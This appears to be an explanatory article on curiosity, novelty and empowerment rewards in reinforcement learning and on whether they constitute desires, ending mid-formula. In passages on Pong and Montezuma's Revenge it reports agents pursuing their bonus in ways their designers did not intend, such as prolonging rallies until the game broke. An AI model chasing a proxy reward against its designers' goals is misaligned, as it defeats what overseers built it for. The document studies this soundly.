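# Curiosity, novelty and empowerment rewards in machines, and whether they amount to desires

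## Intrinsic rewards, appetites and theories of desire

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Engineers usually tie the reward to performance on a task, such as points scored in a game or the distance a robot has walked. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built programs whose reward depends on something inside the program: how badly it predicted what came next, how seldom it has visited a place, how fast it is learning, or how many options its actions leave open. These are called intrinsic rewards, and researchers have borrowed names for them from psychology, including curiosity, boredom and empowerment.

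The terms "curiosity", "novelty" and "empowerment" suggest that a program with these rewards wants to know things, to explore, or to be in control, roughly as an animal wants food. Whether the program does want these things depends partly on how each reward works and partly on what it takes to want something.

### Agent, policy, reward and value

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each time step the agent (the part of the system that learns and chooses) receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number and often zero. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its policy. Learning consists in adjusting the policy so as to increase the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

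return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

Many agents also learn values. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. Reward and value can easily differ, as Barto (2012) illustrates with backgammon in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. An early move wins nothing by itself, but it may prepare an advance that wins the game much later. A program that has learned accurate values credits the move immediately. Animals show a similar effect. A primary reward such as food works without prior learning, while a secondary reward, such as a tone that has regularly preceded food, works because the animal has learned what it predicts.

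Exploration is hard because values have to start from rewards, and an agent that has never received a reward cannot tell which of its actions were better. The standard remedy is to act at random some of the time. But if the only reward lies at the end of twenty particular actions, with four to choose from at each step, random choice produces the right sequence about once in a trillion attempts. Such rewards are called sparse. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) uses the example of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between rooms and scores only on finding an object or reaching the exit. Agents that explored by random variation tended to jitter around their starting place and almost never scored. An engineer can add rewards for intermediate steps by hand, but this takes expert knowledge and goes wrong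 in unexpected ways. For instance, to reward a robot for every step along the shortest path to its goal, the engineer must first compute that path, which is the problem the robot had to solve.

An intrinsic reward gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. The usual recipe adds it to the task's own reward:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward is tied to a task or an outcome in the world. The intrinsic term is often called a bonus. The designer chooses β, which sets the bonus's weight relative to the extrinsic reward, so at β = 0 only the extrinsic reward counts.

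The weight β on the intrinsic bonus can determine which policy is best. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 after fifty steps, with a discount factor γ = 0.99 and no bonus along the way. At the start, that reward is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Suppose another course of action never earns that reward but yields a bonus of 0.01 at every step, forever. Those bonuses have a discounted sum of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, which is multiplied by β. The best policy therefore completes the task if β is 0.5, but collects the bonus forever if β is 1.

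An intrinsic bonus helps an agent solve its original problem, but it also changes that problem. Barto and Şimşek warned of this in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, and suggested either bonuses that fade with time or an early phase of pure exploration followed by a mature phase in which only the task is rewarded. They tested their agent in a simulated playroom, a five-by-five grid with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing, and making it cry out took fourteen steps. The agent received a bonus for unexpected changes in light and sound. As it learned to produce and predict each change, the bonus for that change shrank and the agent moved on to another. Each skill it learned this way could then be used as part of the fourteen-step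 sequence.

### What makes a reward intrinsic

Barto and Şimşek concluded that "all reward is intrinsic" on Barto's picture of the agent, so ordinary rewards come from within an animal, as curiosity does. Textbook diagrams draw the reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent, but Barto points out that the "agent" in these diagrams is only the component that learns from reward, not a whole animal or robot. The critic, the component that turns states into reward numbers, is part of the animal's nervous system. Food is an object in the world, but the brain produces the reward signal when the animal tastes it, and the strength of that signal depends on how hungry the animal is.

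Location therefore cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. Singh, Lewis and colleagues illustrate this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* with the research that gave intrinsic motivation its name. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work at mechanical puzzles for hours without food or any other extrinsic reward. The puzzle's appeal depended partly on the puzzle itself, which was outside the monkey, just as food's appeal depends partly on the state of the stomach, which is inside.

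Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ, at least roughly, in the kind of information the signal depends on. Two agents that make the same winning move in a game get the same points, whatever they did last week, but their novelty bonuses for entering the same room will differ if only one of them has been there before. Novelty depends on memory, and surprise on expectation. Hunger also depends on an inner state, but that state is blood sugar, not what the animal has learned. Barto distinguishes the "informational" parts of the inner environment from the "vegetative" ones. Barto and Şimşek had earlier drawn the line between rewards built for one problem and rewards meant to help with many. Barto came to think there is no sharp line, only a continuum that runs, on his evolutionary account, from signals closely tied to survival to signals loosely tied to it. The informational test works well enough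 for the rewards discussed here, since they all depend on the agent's own predictions, visits, learning or options.

An intrinsic reward is also a primary one, because the designer builds it in and the agent doesn't have to learn, for example, that new rooms tend to contain points. Singh and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that animal exploration is primary in the same sense. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with being fed. The chance to explore also continues to motivate an animal without being paired again with food or another primary reward, whereas a secondary reward stops motivating it unless the primary reward follows often enough.

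### The marks of an appetite

Hunger is the obvious appetite to compare with intrinsic rewards. It grows while an animal goes without food, subsides when the animal eats, and later returns. The psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive theory was dominant in the 1940s, explained all motivation this way. In his theory, a bodily deficit produces a drive, the drive energises behaviour, and reducing the deficit reinforces the behaviour that reduced it.

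In a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer, which Barto describes, rats learned to run down an alley for food, and those trained hungry ran faster than those trained fed. A third group was trained hungry and then fed before facing the same alley. These rats slowed down at once, without first having to eat the food and discover that it was now worth less to them. An appetite is therefore more than a habit formed by past deprivation, because the animal's present state governs what it does.

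Exploration fits this pattern badly. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Several of Hull's successors simply added a curiosity drive and a manipulation drive to his list. Robert White, in an influential paper of 1959, objected that this would stretch the idea of a drive until nobody could recognise it. No tissue is short of anything when an animal explores. There is no climax corresponding to the meal, only a gradual waning. And animals go out of their way to find novelty, which raises the supposed drive when on Hull's theory only lowering it should reward them. (Hull's model does not fit eating perfectly either, since animals that are not hungry still have favourite foods and will eat for the taste.)

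Reinforcement learning, as engineers normally set it up, is even less like hunger, because no amount of return counts as enough. Barto compares someone looking for a particular website, who stops on finding it, with someone looking for the best-tasting wine, who must in principle go on until they have sampled every wine. An agent that maximises return is like the person looking for the best wine. A bonus has a point of satiety only if the designer's formula gives it one.

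### Theories of desire

Some people plainly want to explore even when they have no bodily lack, so a desire need not be an appetite. Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, likes the thought of it, keeps thinking about it, and believes tea is a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these makes her state a desire and which merely accompany it.

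The most widely held view defines desire in terms of action. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This is too broad, because a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but has no desire to. The usual revision adds belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* likely to bring it about. An agent with a novelty bonus that has learned to head for unfamiliar rooms meets the simple definition, but the revised one is harder to meet. Many agents store only a mapping from states to actions or values, and it is difficult to find in them a belief about where an action leads. Others learn a model of their environment and search ahead through it before acting. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* attributes a minimal sort of agency to both kinds, but attributes a form that may reasonably be called acting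 for reasons only to the second. On the action theory, then, whether an agent has desires depends at least as much on its architecture as on its bonus.

A second group of philosophers defines desire in terms of pleasure. On their view, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to enjoy its seeming true and to dislike its seeming false. This counts against treating the bonus as a desire, since it is one number added to another. The standard formulation of reinforcement learning, Barto notes, does not mention feelings, so anyone who wants to credit such an agent with desire on these grounds needs a separate argument that it feels anything. But the theory is also open to challenge. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, cites a 1991 study of hospitalised heroin addicts who could earn an injection by pressing a lever three thousand times within forty-five minutes. They did it for morphine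 doses so low that they rated them worthless, but not for salt water. Tan concludes that something can be a reward to a person without giving any pleasure. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder instead explains pleasure in terms of desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports his view that pleasure is the representation of a net increase in desire satisfaction. If that is right, we have to settle whether a machine has desires before asking what pleases it.

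On a third view, to desire something is to believe that it is good, or for it to appear good. A value function ranks states from worse to better, but a value is strictly only a forecast of return, so a highly ranked state may not appear good to the agent. Rats raise a similar difficulty, since they surely want to get away from cats but seem to have no idea of goodness. A defender of the theory can either deny that rats have desires or allow that something may appear good to a creature that lacks the concept. The second reply is more believable, and it leaves open the possibility that a value function makes some states appear good to an agent.

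Schroeder's own theory bears most directly on the subject. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists reward-based learning as the third main candidate for the nature of desire, beside action and pleasure. He argues that a single dopamine-releasing system in the brain contributes to action, pleasure and learning, and holds that the essential effect of its output is to drive learning. Tan adopts the resulting definition, on which a creature intrinsically desires P when it uses its ability to represent P "to constitute P as a reward". This means that representing P as being the case helps to produce a learning signal that strengthens whatever dispositions were at work. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder built a moral psychology on this theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Tan applies the theory of desire to actor-critic systems, in which one component chooses actions and another predicts return and corrects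 both components, and concludes that such programs can plausibly have desires.

An agent with a bonus comes closer to desire on this theory than on any of the others, because a bonus is meant to feed the learning signal. But the theory also requires the agent to *represent* the thing supposedly desired, and a stored number may or may not do that. Suppose a program counts its visits to each room and gives a bonus of one divided by the count. The count carries information about whether a room is new, but the theory of desire does not by itself settle whether this is enough for the program to represent the room as new.

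A second difficulty arises because engineers often switch learning off once training is over. The finished agent may still head for unfamiliar rooms, but nothing it represents now drives any learning. On the action theory it still has its desire, if it ever had one, but on Schroeder's theory the desire seems to have gone. Some will take that as a reason to doubt Schroeder's theory. Schroeder concedes in his Stanford entry that this theory has the least intuitive appeal of all, because it permits a creature to desire sunny days without being pleased by them or moved to do anything about them.

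On holistic theories, a creature desires something if it shows enough of the usual signs of desire. These theories don't single out one sign or set an exact threshold. A bonus-driven agent partly qualifies, and more so if it can also plan or if it attends to what bears on its goal. This seems the safest approach, given how much the single-feature theories disagree about the same machine, provided one reports the signs separately and does not add them up too soon.

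### The designer's reason and the agent's

Philosophers call a desire intrinsic if the agent wants something at least partly for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it only as a means to something else. "Intrinsic" has a different meaning in "intrinsic reward", where it refers to the source of the signal's information. An agent that receives intrinsic rewards therefore does not necessarily have an intrinsic desire, or any desire.

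Designers nearly always add a bonus for instrumental reasons. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat the choice of an agent's internal rewards as an optimisation problem, in which the designer looks for the internal reward that leads a limited agent to do best by the *designer's* goals. That reward can differ from the goals themselves. Someone who adds a novelty bonus for *Montezuma's Revenge* wants a high score and has no interest in seeing new rooms. But the bonus doesn't refer to the score, so if training on it produces a desire, this may well be a desire for new rooms as such, in an agent that has no idea why anyone chose to reward seeing them. Conversely, an engineer who labels a module "curiosity" is only expressing a hope about what the module will do.

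It also doesn't follow that the agent wants the reward. A forum essay, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, likens a learning algorithm that plans with a model to an agent with desires together with "a little demon" that manipulates them. On that picture, the demon uses the reward signal to change what the agent wants. The agent might end up wanting new rooms, the bonus itself, or something that merely coincided with new rooms during training, and knowing that it was trained on the signal isn't enough to tell which.

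### Four questions for each mechanism

The theories disagree, but between them they point to things one can check in an actual system.

1. **What does the signal track?** The answer limits what a desire formed by it could be for. A bonus for being wrong and a bonus for becoming less wrong both go by the name of curiosity, and they pay for different things.

2. **Does getting it quiet the pursuit?** Food does this to hunger, and Mollenauer's rats slowed down as soon as they were fed. A bonus may shrink because the agent has obtained something, because the same stimulus has kept recurring, or not at all.

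3. **Does the agent seek it for its own sake?** An agent might explore because exploring has led to points. One can test for this as psychologists did with secondary rewards, by cutting the link to the points, letting the agent go on learning, and seeing whether the exploring dies out.

4. **Can the agent represent what it lacks, and act flexibly to get it?** A rat that knows where the food is will look for another way round when someone blocks the alley. An agent that has merely learned to turn left at the blue door will go on turning left, even after the unexplored room has moved to the right.

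## How rewards for surprise and novelty work

To reward exploration, a designer needs a quantity that the agent can compute and that tends to be high in unexplored territory. Examples are the error in the agent's predictions and the rarity of the current state among those it has visited. Random network distillation, a method from 2018, gives the agent an artificial prediction problem and uses its error on that problem to estimate rarity. Rewards based on these quantities often lead an agent to the same places, since an unfamiliar room is usually also unpredictable. But they measure different things, and what each reward measures limits what an agent could learn to want from it.

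### Prediction error

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a reward for prediction error in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), and Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first version to 1990. The system has two parts. A controller chooses the actions. A world model takes the current observation and the chosen action, and predicts the next observation. When that observation arrives, the system computes how far off the prediction was. In its simplest form:

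bonus = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

An observation is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The double bars and the square mean that the system subtracts one list from the other entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up.

The same prediction error trains both the world model, which learns to reduce it, and the controller, which is rewarded for increasing it. The controller can succeed only by going where the world model still predicts badly. The world model then improves there, the reward shrinks, and the controller has to go somewhere else. This needs no new learning algorithm, because the controller learns from this reward exactly as it would learn from points in a game. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber described a different controller, which seeks situations where it expects to learn something. The difference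 matters when part of the world is random, because prediction error can stay high there even when there is nothing left to learn.

The proposal leaves open what the world model should predict. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) explains why the raw pixels of the next image are a bad target. If an agent is looking at a tree in a breeze, the breeze is hard to model, and the position of each leaf in the next image is even harder to predict. The error stays high, so the agent can keep collecting its bonus by watching the leaves, although their motion makes no difference to anything it can do. Predicting pixels also gives more weight to whatever covers a larger area. A key that vanishes when the agent picks it up may change a few dozen pixels, while the leaves change thousands.

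Pathak and colleagues therefore sort the sources of change in an image into three kinds: things the agent controls, such as its own position; things it cannot control but that may affect it, such as a car with another driver; and things it cannot control and that cannot affect it, such as the leaves. A good prediction target would include the first two kinds and leave out the third. Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, is meant to learn such a target in four steps.

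1. An encoder network turns the image before the action and the image after it into two short lists of features, φ(s) and φ(s′). In their experiments each list has 288 numbers.

2. An *inverse model* takes both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder as well as the inverse model itself. The positions of the leaves don't help anyone guess whether the agent turned left, so nothing in this training pushes the encoder to record them.

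3. A *forward model* takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′). Call its prediction φ̂(s′).

4. The error of the forward model is the bonus:

bonus = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The designer sets η, which scales the bonus. Suppose η = 1 and there are only two features, one for the agent's position and one for whether a door is open. When the agent first pushes the door, the forward model predicts (0.3, 0), meaning the door stays shut, but it opens, giving (0.3, 1). The bonus is ½ × (0² + 1²) = 0.5. After some practice, the forward model predicts (0.3, 0.9), and the same push earns 0.005.

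The argument for leaving out the leaves is sound, but the same training could also drop another driver's car, which usually gives no clue to the agent's own last action either. The inverse model reliably selects only for features that reflect what the agent itself has done. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists as a possible drawback of the method that the features may omit important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

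Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room maze built from the video game *Doom*. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When the shortest route to the vest was 270 steps, the same learning algorithm never found it without a bonus, but the agent with the bonus learned to find it every time. A bonus for errors in predicting pixels did about as well. At 350 steps, the pixel version failed too, while the feature version reached a perfect score in 66 percent of runs (presumably two out of three, since each algorithm had three runs). When the researchers filled 40 percent of the image with random noise in the 270-step version, the feature-based agent still succeeded and the pixel-based one struggled. They also tried replacing the bonus with random numbers, and no agent that received those ever reached the vest, so an extra reward doesn't help merely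 by keeping the agent active.

They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with the bonus as its only reward. It crossed more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it was not directly rewarded for either. Their explanation is that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game, which the forward model soon predicts well. Some of this skill carried over to other levels. Without further training, the agent travelled an average distance of 319 on the third level, against 42 for an agent trained from scratch there for more than three times as long. On the second level, which has a night-time colour scheme, it travelled only 32. The agent had therefore learned more than the layout of one level, but its skill still depended on how a level looked.

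### Visit counts

A novelty bonus can do without predictions about what actions lead to. In the simplest case the program keeps a tally N of its visits to each state and computes:

bonus = β/√N

With the weight β set to 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

The square root comes from statistics. Halving the uncertainty in an estimate of an average takes four times as many observations, so a bonus proportional to 1/√N reflects how unsure the agent should still be about a state's value. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites two theoretical results on the choice. Strehl and Littman's algorithm, which uses a bonus of this form, has a proven limit on how far the agent falls short of the best policy. Kolter and Ng showed that no algorithm can have a comparable guarantee if its bonus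 never exceeds a fixed multiple of 1/N, because the bonus shrinks so fast that the agent may stop visiting a state before it has learned enough about it.

Counting stops working when the states are images. Moving an enemy one pixel to the left creates a new state, so nearly every count is zero and the bonus is the same almost everywhere.

Bellemare and colleagues replace the tally with a *pseudo-count*, which treats similar images as partly the same. They begin with a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each image on the basis of the images it has learned from so far. Their version shrinks the screen to 42 by 42 pixels in a few shades of grey, predicts each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left, and multiplies the resulting probabilities together. It takes no account of the order in which the images came. The computation for a new image x goes like this:

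1. The density model gives the probability of x before learning from it. Call this ρ.

2. The model learns from x once.

3. The model gives the probability of x again. Call this ρ′. It is normally a little higher.

4. The program works out how many earlier sightings would explain a rise of that size.

For the last step, suppose the model behaved like a simple tally, with N̂ sightings of x among n̂ images in total. Its probability for x would be N̂/n̂ before the new sighting and (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1) after it. If these equal ρ and ρ′, there are two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is:

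N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting of an image raises its probability ρ from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97/0.01, or about 1.9, and the bonus 1/√N̂ is about 0.72. If ρ rises only to 0.0202, the pseudo-count is about 98 and the bonus about 0.10. The first bonus is about seven times the second, even though the image's probability was 0.02 beforehand in both cases. The difference comes from how far the sighting moves the probability, and a well-supported estimate hardly moves.

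In the experiments, the bonus was β/√(N̂ + 0.01), with β = 0.05 for the main agent. The added 0.01 prevents division by zero when the pseudo-count N̂ is zero, and caps the bonus at 0.5.

Bellemare and colleagues tested the pseudo-count on *Freeway*, a game in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road. Their agent alternated between waiting and walking upwards, for 250,000 frames at a time. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero the first time and grew roughly in line with the real number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time. It was always lower than the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken occupied far more often. It also rose slowly while the chicken waited, because pictures of a waiting chicken partly resemble pictures of a successful one. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true numbers,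 so they are useful for ranking states by familiarity but not as literal counts of visits.

The formula also connects novelty to learning. The *prediction gain*, log ρ′ − log ρ, is the improvement in the density model's prediction of an image after it learns from that image. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this gain is at most 1/N̂. In the worked example, the gain is 0.41 for the unfamiliar image and 0.01 for the familiar one, against limits of 0.52 and 0.01. They conclude that counting visits and rewarding learning progress are closely related ways of exploring. This is right about the density model, but that model learns how common various images are, so an agent could push its pseudo-counts very high without learning what any of its actions do.

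Faults in the density model also distort the pseudo-count. If the model stopped learning altogether, ρ′ would equal ρ, the pseudo-count would be infinite, and even a new room would bring no novelty reward. A model that kept changing sharply with every image would keep the pseudo-count low, so old rooms would go on looking new. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) examines this dependence by replacing the simple density model with a stronger neural network called PixelCNN. The paper notes that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time.

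### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to get something like a count from prediction error. They use two neural networks. The *target* network has random weights that never change. It takes an image x and turns it into a list of numbers f(x), which have no meaning in themselves. The *predictor* network takes the same image and tries to produce the same list. Its attempt is f̂(x), and it learns from the images that the agent encounters. The bonus is its error:

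bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

This works because neural networks usually predict more accurately on inputs similar to those they were trained on. After training on thousands of images of one room, the predictor closely matches the target on images of that room. An image of a different room produces a larger error, and so a larger bonus. The researchers first tested this on handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on images of zeros and a smaller number of images of another digit, keeping the total number of images fixed, then measured its error on new images of the other digit. The error fell as the share of that digit in the training images rose.

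Burda and colleagues point out that a sufficiently good learner would defeat the method. The predictor could in principle learn to reproduce the target network exactly, and it would then make no errors anywhere, even in rooms the agent had never entered. In the digit experiment, ordinary training didn't generalise this well. The bonus therefore depends on the predictor being a somewhat limited learner, and a more capable predictor might make the agent explore less.

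Burda and colleagues distinguish four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few similar examples. The outcome may be random. The model may lack information it needs or be too simple to represent the answer. Training may also have failed to find the best version of the model. Only the lack of examples is a sign of novelty. Random network distillation removes two large sources of unwanted bonus. The target network always gives the same output for the same image, which removes the randomness behind the noisy-TV problem, and the designers can make the predictor large enough to represent that output. Imperfect training remains an unwanted source of bonus.

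Random network distillation also changes what the error measures. A forward model predicts what will happen next, so its error can indicate that the agent doesn't understand the consequences of an action. The predictor in random network distillation receives only an image, without the action the agent took or what came before. Its error therefore measures how unfamiliar the image is, and it can be low even when the agent doesn't understand how something works. Suppose an agent has tossed a coin a thousand times. It can't predict the next toss, but it has seen both faces often, so the predictor matches the target on both and the bonus is close to zero. Or suppose the agent has pulled a lever many times and it has always rung a bell, but today it turns on a light. If the agent has often seen the light on, the bonus is again close to zero, though a forward model would be badly wrong.

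### Fifty-four environments without a score

In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested how agents behave when a prediction-error bonus is their only reward. They used 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two simulated robot tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. The agents never received the score during training. The researchers recorded it only to measure how well the agents played.

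They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, which can itself help an agent learn to play well. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded only for each moment it stays alive can score well. Without the signal, dying only returns the agent to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start most often and could predict it best.

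The bonus was the error of a forward model, and the study compared several things for it to predict. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Features from an inverse model, as in Pathak and colleagues' method, worked well. The output of a fixed random network also worked well, which surprised the researchers. (This differs from the later method of random network distillation because the forward model still has to predict the *next* image's features from the current image and the action.) The agents collected more points than an agent acting at random in 75 percent of the Atari games with inverse-model features and in 70 percent with random features. The paper's appendix gives 71 and 67 percent for most of training.

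Playing better than chance is a low standard, and some agents failed to meet it, in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* for example. But the agents never received the games' scores. In *Mario*, with more copies of the game running in parallel, an agent discovered eleven levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant with eight joints started to move in a way that resembled walking.

Burda and colleagues attribute much of this to the games' designers, who put new things where progress leads in order to hold players' interest. An agent that follows new things will therefore make progress. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent seeking surprise can score points as a by-product, because each brick it destroys leaves a more complicated pattern that is harder to predict. Losing all its lives brings back the complete wall, which it has seen many times.

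In *Pong*, pursuing the bonus stopped improving the agent's score. Its games kept getting longer, which means that it was prolonging rallies rather than trying to win. When the researchers put a bonus-driven agent in charge of both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that they broke the game software, which began cycling through background colours and stopped responding. The agent had learned to keep the ball in play, though someone who watched only the first part of training might have said that it wanted to get better at *Pong*.

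### *Montezuma's Revenge*

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of exploration because its rewards are sparse and can be hundreds of steps apart. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to a door. The first level has 24 rooms.

Bellemare and colleagues compared the same learning algorithm with and without their pseudo-count bonus. After 50 million frames of play, the agent without the bonus had seen two rooms, while the agent with it had seen fifteen and averaged 2,461 points. With the bonus, the average rose to 3,439 points after 100 million frames, higher than any earlier agent's, and one run consistently scored 6,600. But the bonus was not enough by itself. When it was combined with another learning algorithm, the average after 200 million frames was only 142.5 points if losing a life counted as the end of a game, and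 1,127 if it did not.

For their own experiments on the game, Burda and colleagues changed how the agent combines its rewards. They describe a player attempting a difficult jump to reach what may be a secret room. A failed jump ends the game and the chance of more points in it, but the player can start again and still find the room. They therefore count expected novelty rewards past the end of a game, but not expected points. If points also carried over, an agent could collect an easy early reward, die on purpose and repeat this forever. The agent learns separate values for future points and future novelty and adds them together, which also lets the designer apply a different discount factor to each.

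Even without any reward for points, agents with the distillation bonus regularly found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. They also scored points, because a player needs keys to reach new rooms and picking up keys earns points. With both kinds of reward, Burda and colleagues compared their method with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a bonus for forward-model error, on six games chosen for their sparse rewards:

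| Game | Distillation bonus | No bonus | Forward-model bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The score of 8,152 was well above the average human's and more than twice the best earlier average that Burda and colleagues cite, 3,700. The agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In one run of a longer experiment, it visited all 24, completed the first level once and scored 17,500. The agent with the forward-model bonus did worse than one with no bonus, because it started moving back and forth between two rooms, where randomness in the game's controls kept its prediction error high.

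Most of Burda and colleagues' runs used almost two billion frames, about twenty times as many as the pseudo-count agent used to score 3,439 points, so the two scores don't show how much better one bonus is than the other. Even an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps, which means many times in a run of this length, and several methods without special exploration had already averaged about 2,500 points. The distillation bonus clearly helped in three of the six games but made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and the agent found nothing in *Pitfall!*.

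The agent also rarely finished the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has four keys and six doors. Each key can be used only once, so the player must save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors shut, although opening those brings points at once. Burda and colleagues conclude that their bonus is good for exploring the results of short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but doesn't produce exploration that depends on a long-term plan.

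All these scores were records in 2016 and 2018, and they don't settle which method does best on hard exploration problems today. Researchers have continued to modify the distillation bonus. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), for instance, aims to correct inconsistencies in the bonus's size. Its program samples the target's output from a normal distribution instead of using one fixed output for each image, which allows a more exact analysis of how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, and the paper acknowledges that this may not hold for similar states.

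### What each signal tracks

A prediction-error bonus tracks the gap between what the forward model predicted and what happened. Knowledge affects the bonus only by reducing it, so the bonus is not a reward for gaining knowledge. If the bonus gave an agent a desire, the most literal candidate would be a desire for outcomes that the forward model gets wrong. With Pathak and colleagues' features, that desire would be limited to outcomes that the agent's own actions change.

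Visit counts and pseudo-counts track how often the agent has seen a state or something like it. For pseudo-counts, what counts as similar depends on the density model and may differ from what we would consider similar. Random network distillation also tracks novelty, by measuring how little an image resembles the ones its predictor has learned from. Suppose an agent looks through a doorway and correctly predicts the view from the other side, where it has never stood. A forward-model bonus gives it almost nothing for going through, while a novelty bonus may still reward the new view.

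After the distillation agent had collected all the points it could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates and getting on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that it did this because dangerous positions are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience. The object of such a desire is easy to misidentify, since the behaviour looks like a taste for danger even though the signal contains no information about danger as such.

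The agent also need not track the quantity that the bonus measures. In these systems a separate module computes the bonus, and the policy chooses actions based on the images on the screen. The policy never receives the count or the prediction error as an input; they affect it only by changing what it learns. When Pathak and colleagues ran their *Mario* agent on the third level without further training, the bonus could no longer affect it, but the agent still advanced through the level. It may have learned to look for unpredictable outcomes, or only to keep moving right and jump over obstacles, which is nearly always how to find such outcomes in that game.

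## When the reward pays for noise: the noisy-TV problem and its repairs

An agent given a bonus for prediction error moves on to new things only where learning can shrink the error. If part of the world is random, the error there never disappears, and the agent can keep collecting the bonus forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent stops exploring because it has found a television showing static.

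### Why the error stays high

Suppose an agent can pull a lever or toss a fair coin. Its forward model's squared error on the lever halves with each pull. If heads is recorded as 1 and tails as 0, the model's best prediction for the coin is 0.5. That prediction is off by 0.5 however the coin lands, so its squared error is always 0.25.

| Visit | Lever: error | Coin: error | Lever: drop in error | Coin: drop in error |
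|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

If the bonus is the error, the coin gives a larger bonus than the lever from the fourth visit onwards. The lever's bonuses never total more than 2, and eight coin tosses give 2. If the bonus is instead the *drop* in error since the last visit, the coin gives no bonus.

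Burda and colleagues make the same point about a bonus equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Even when the model is perfect, the expected bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, which measures its average unpredictability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die about 2.6 bits, so an agent with perfect models of both would earn more on average by rolling the die. Outcomes that are fixed but hidden from the agent, such as the order of a shuffled pack of cards, have the same effect.

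Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard result from statistics to say what a better bonus would measure:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

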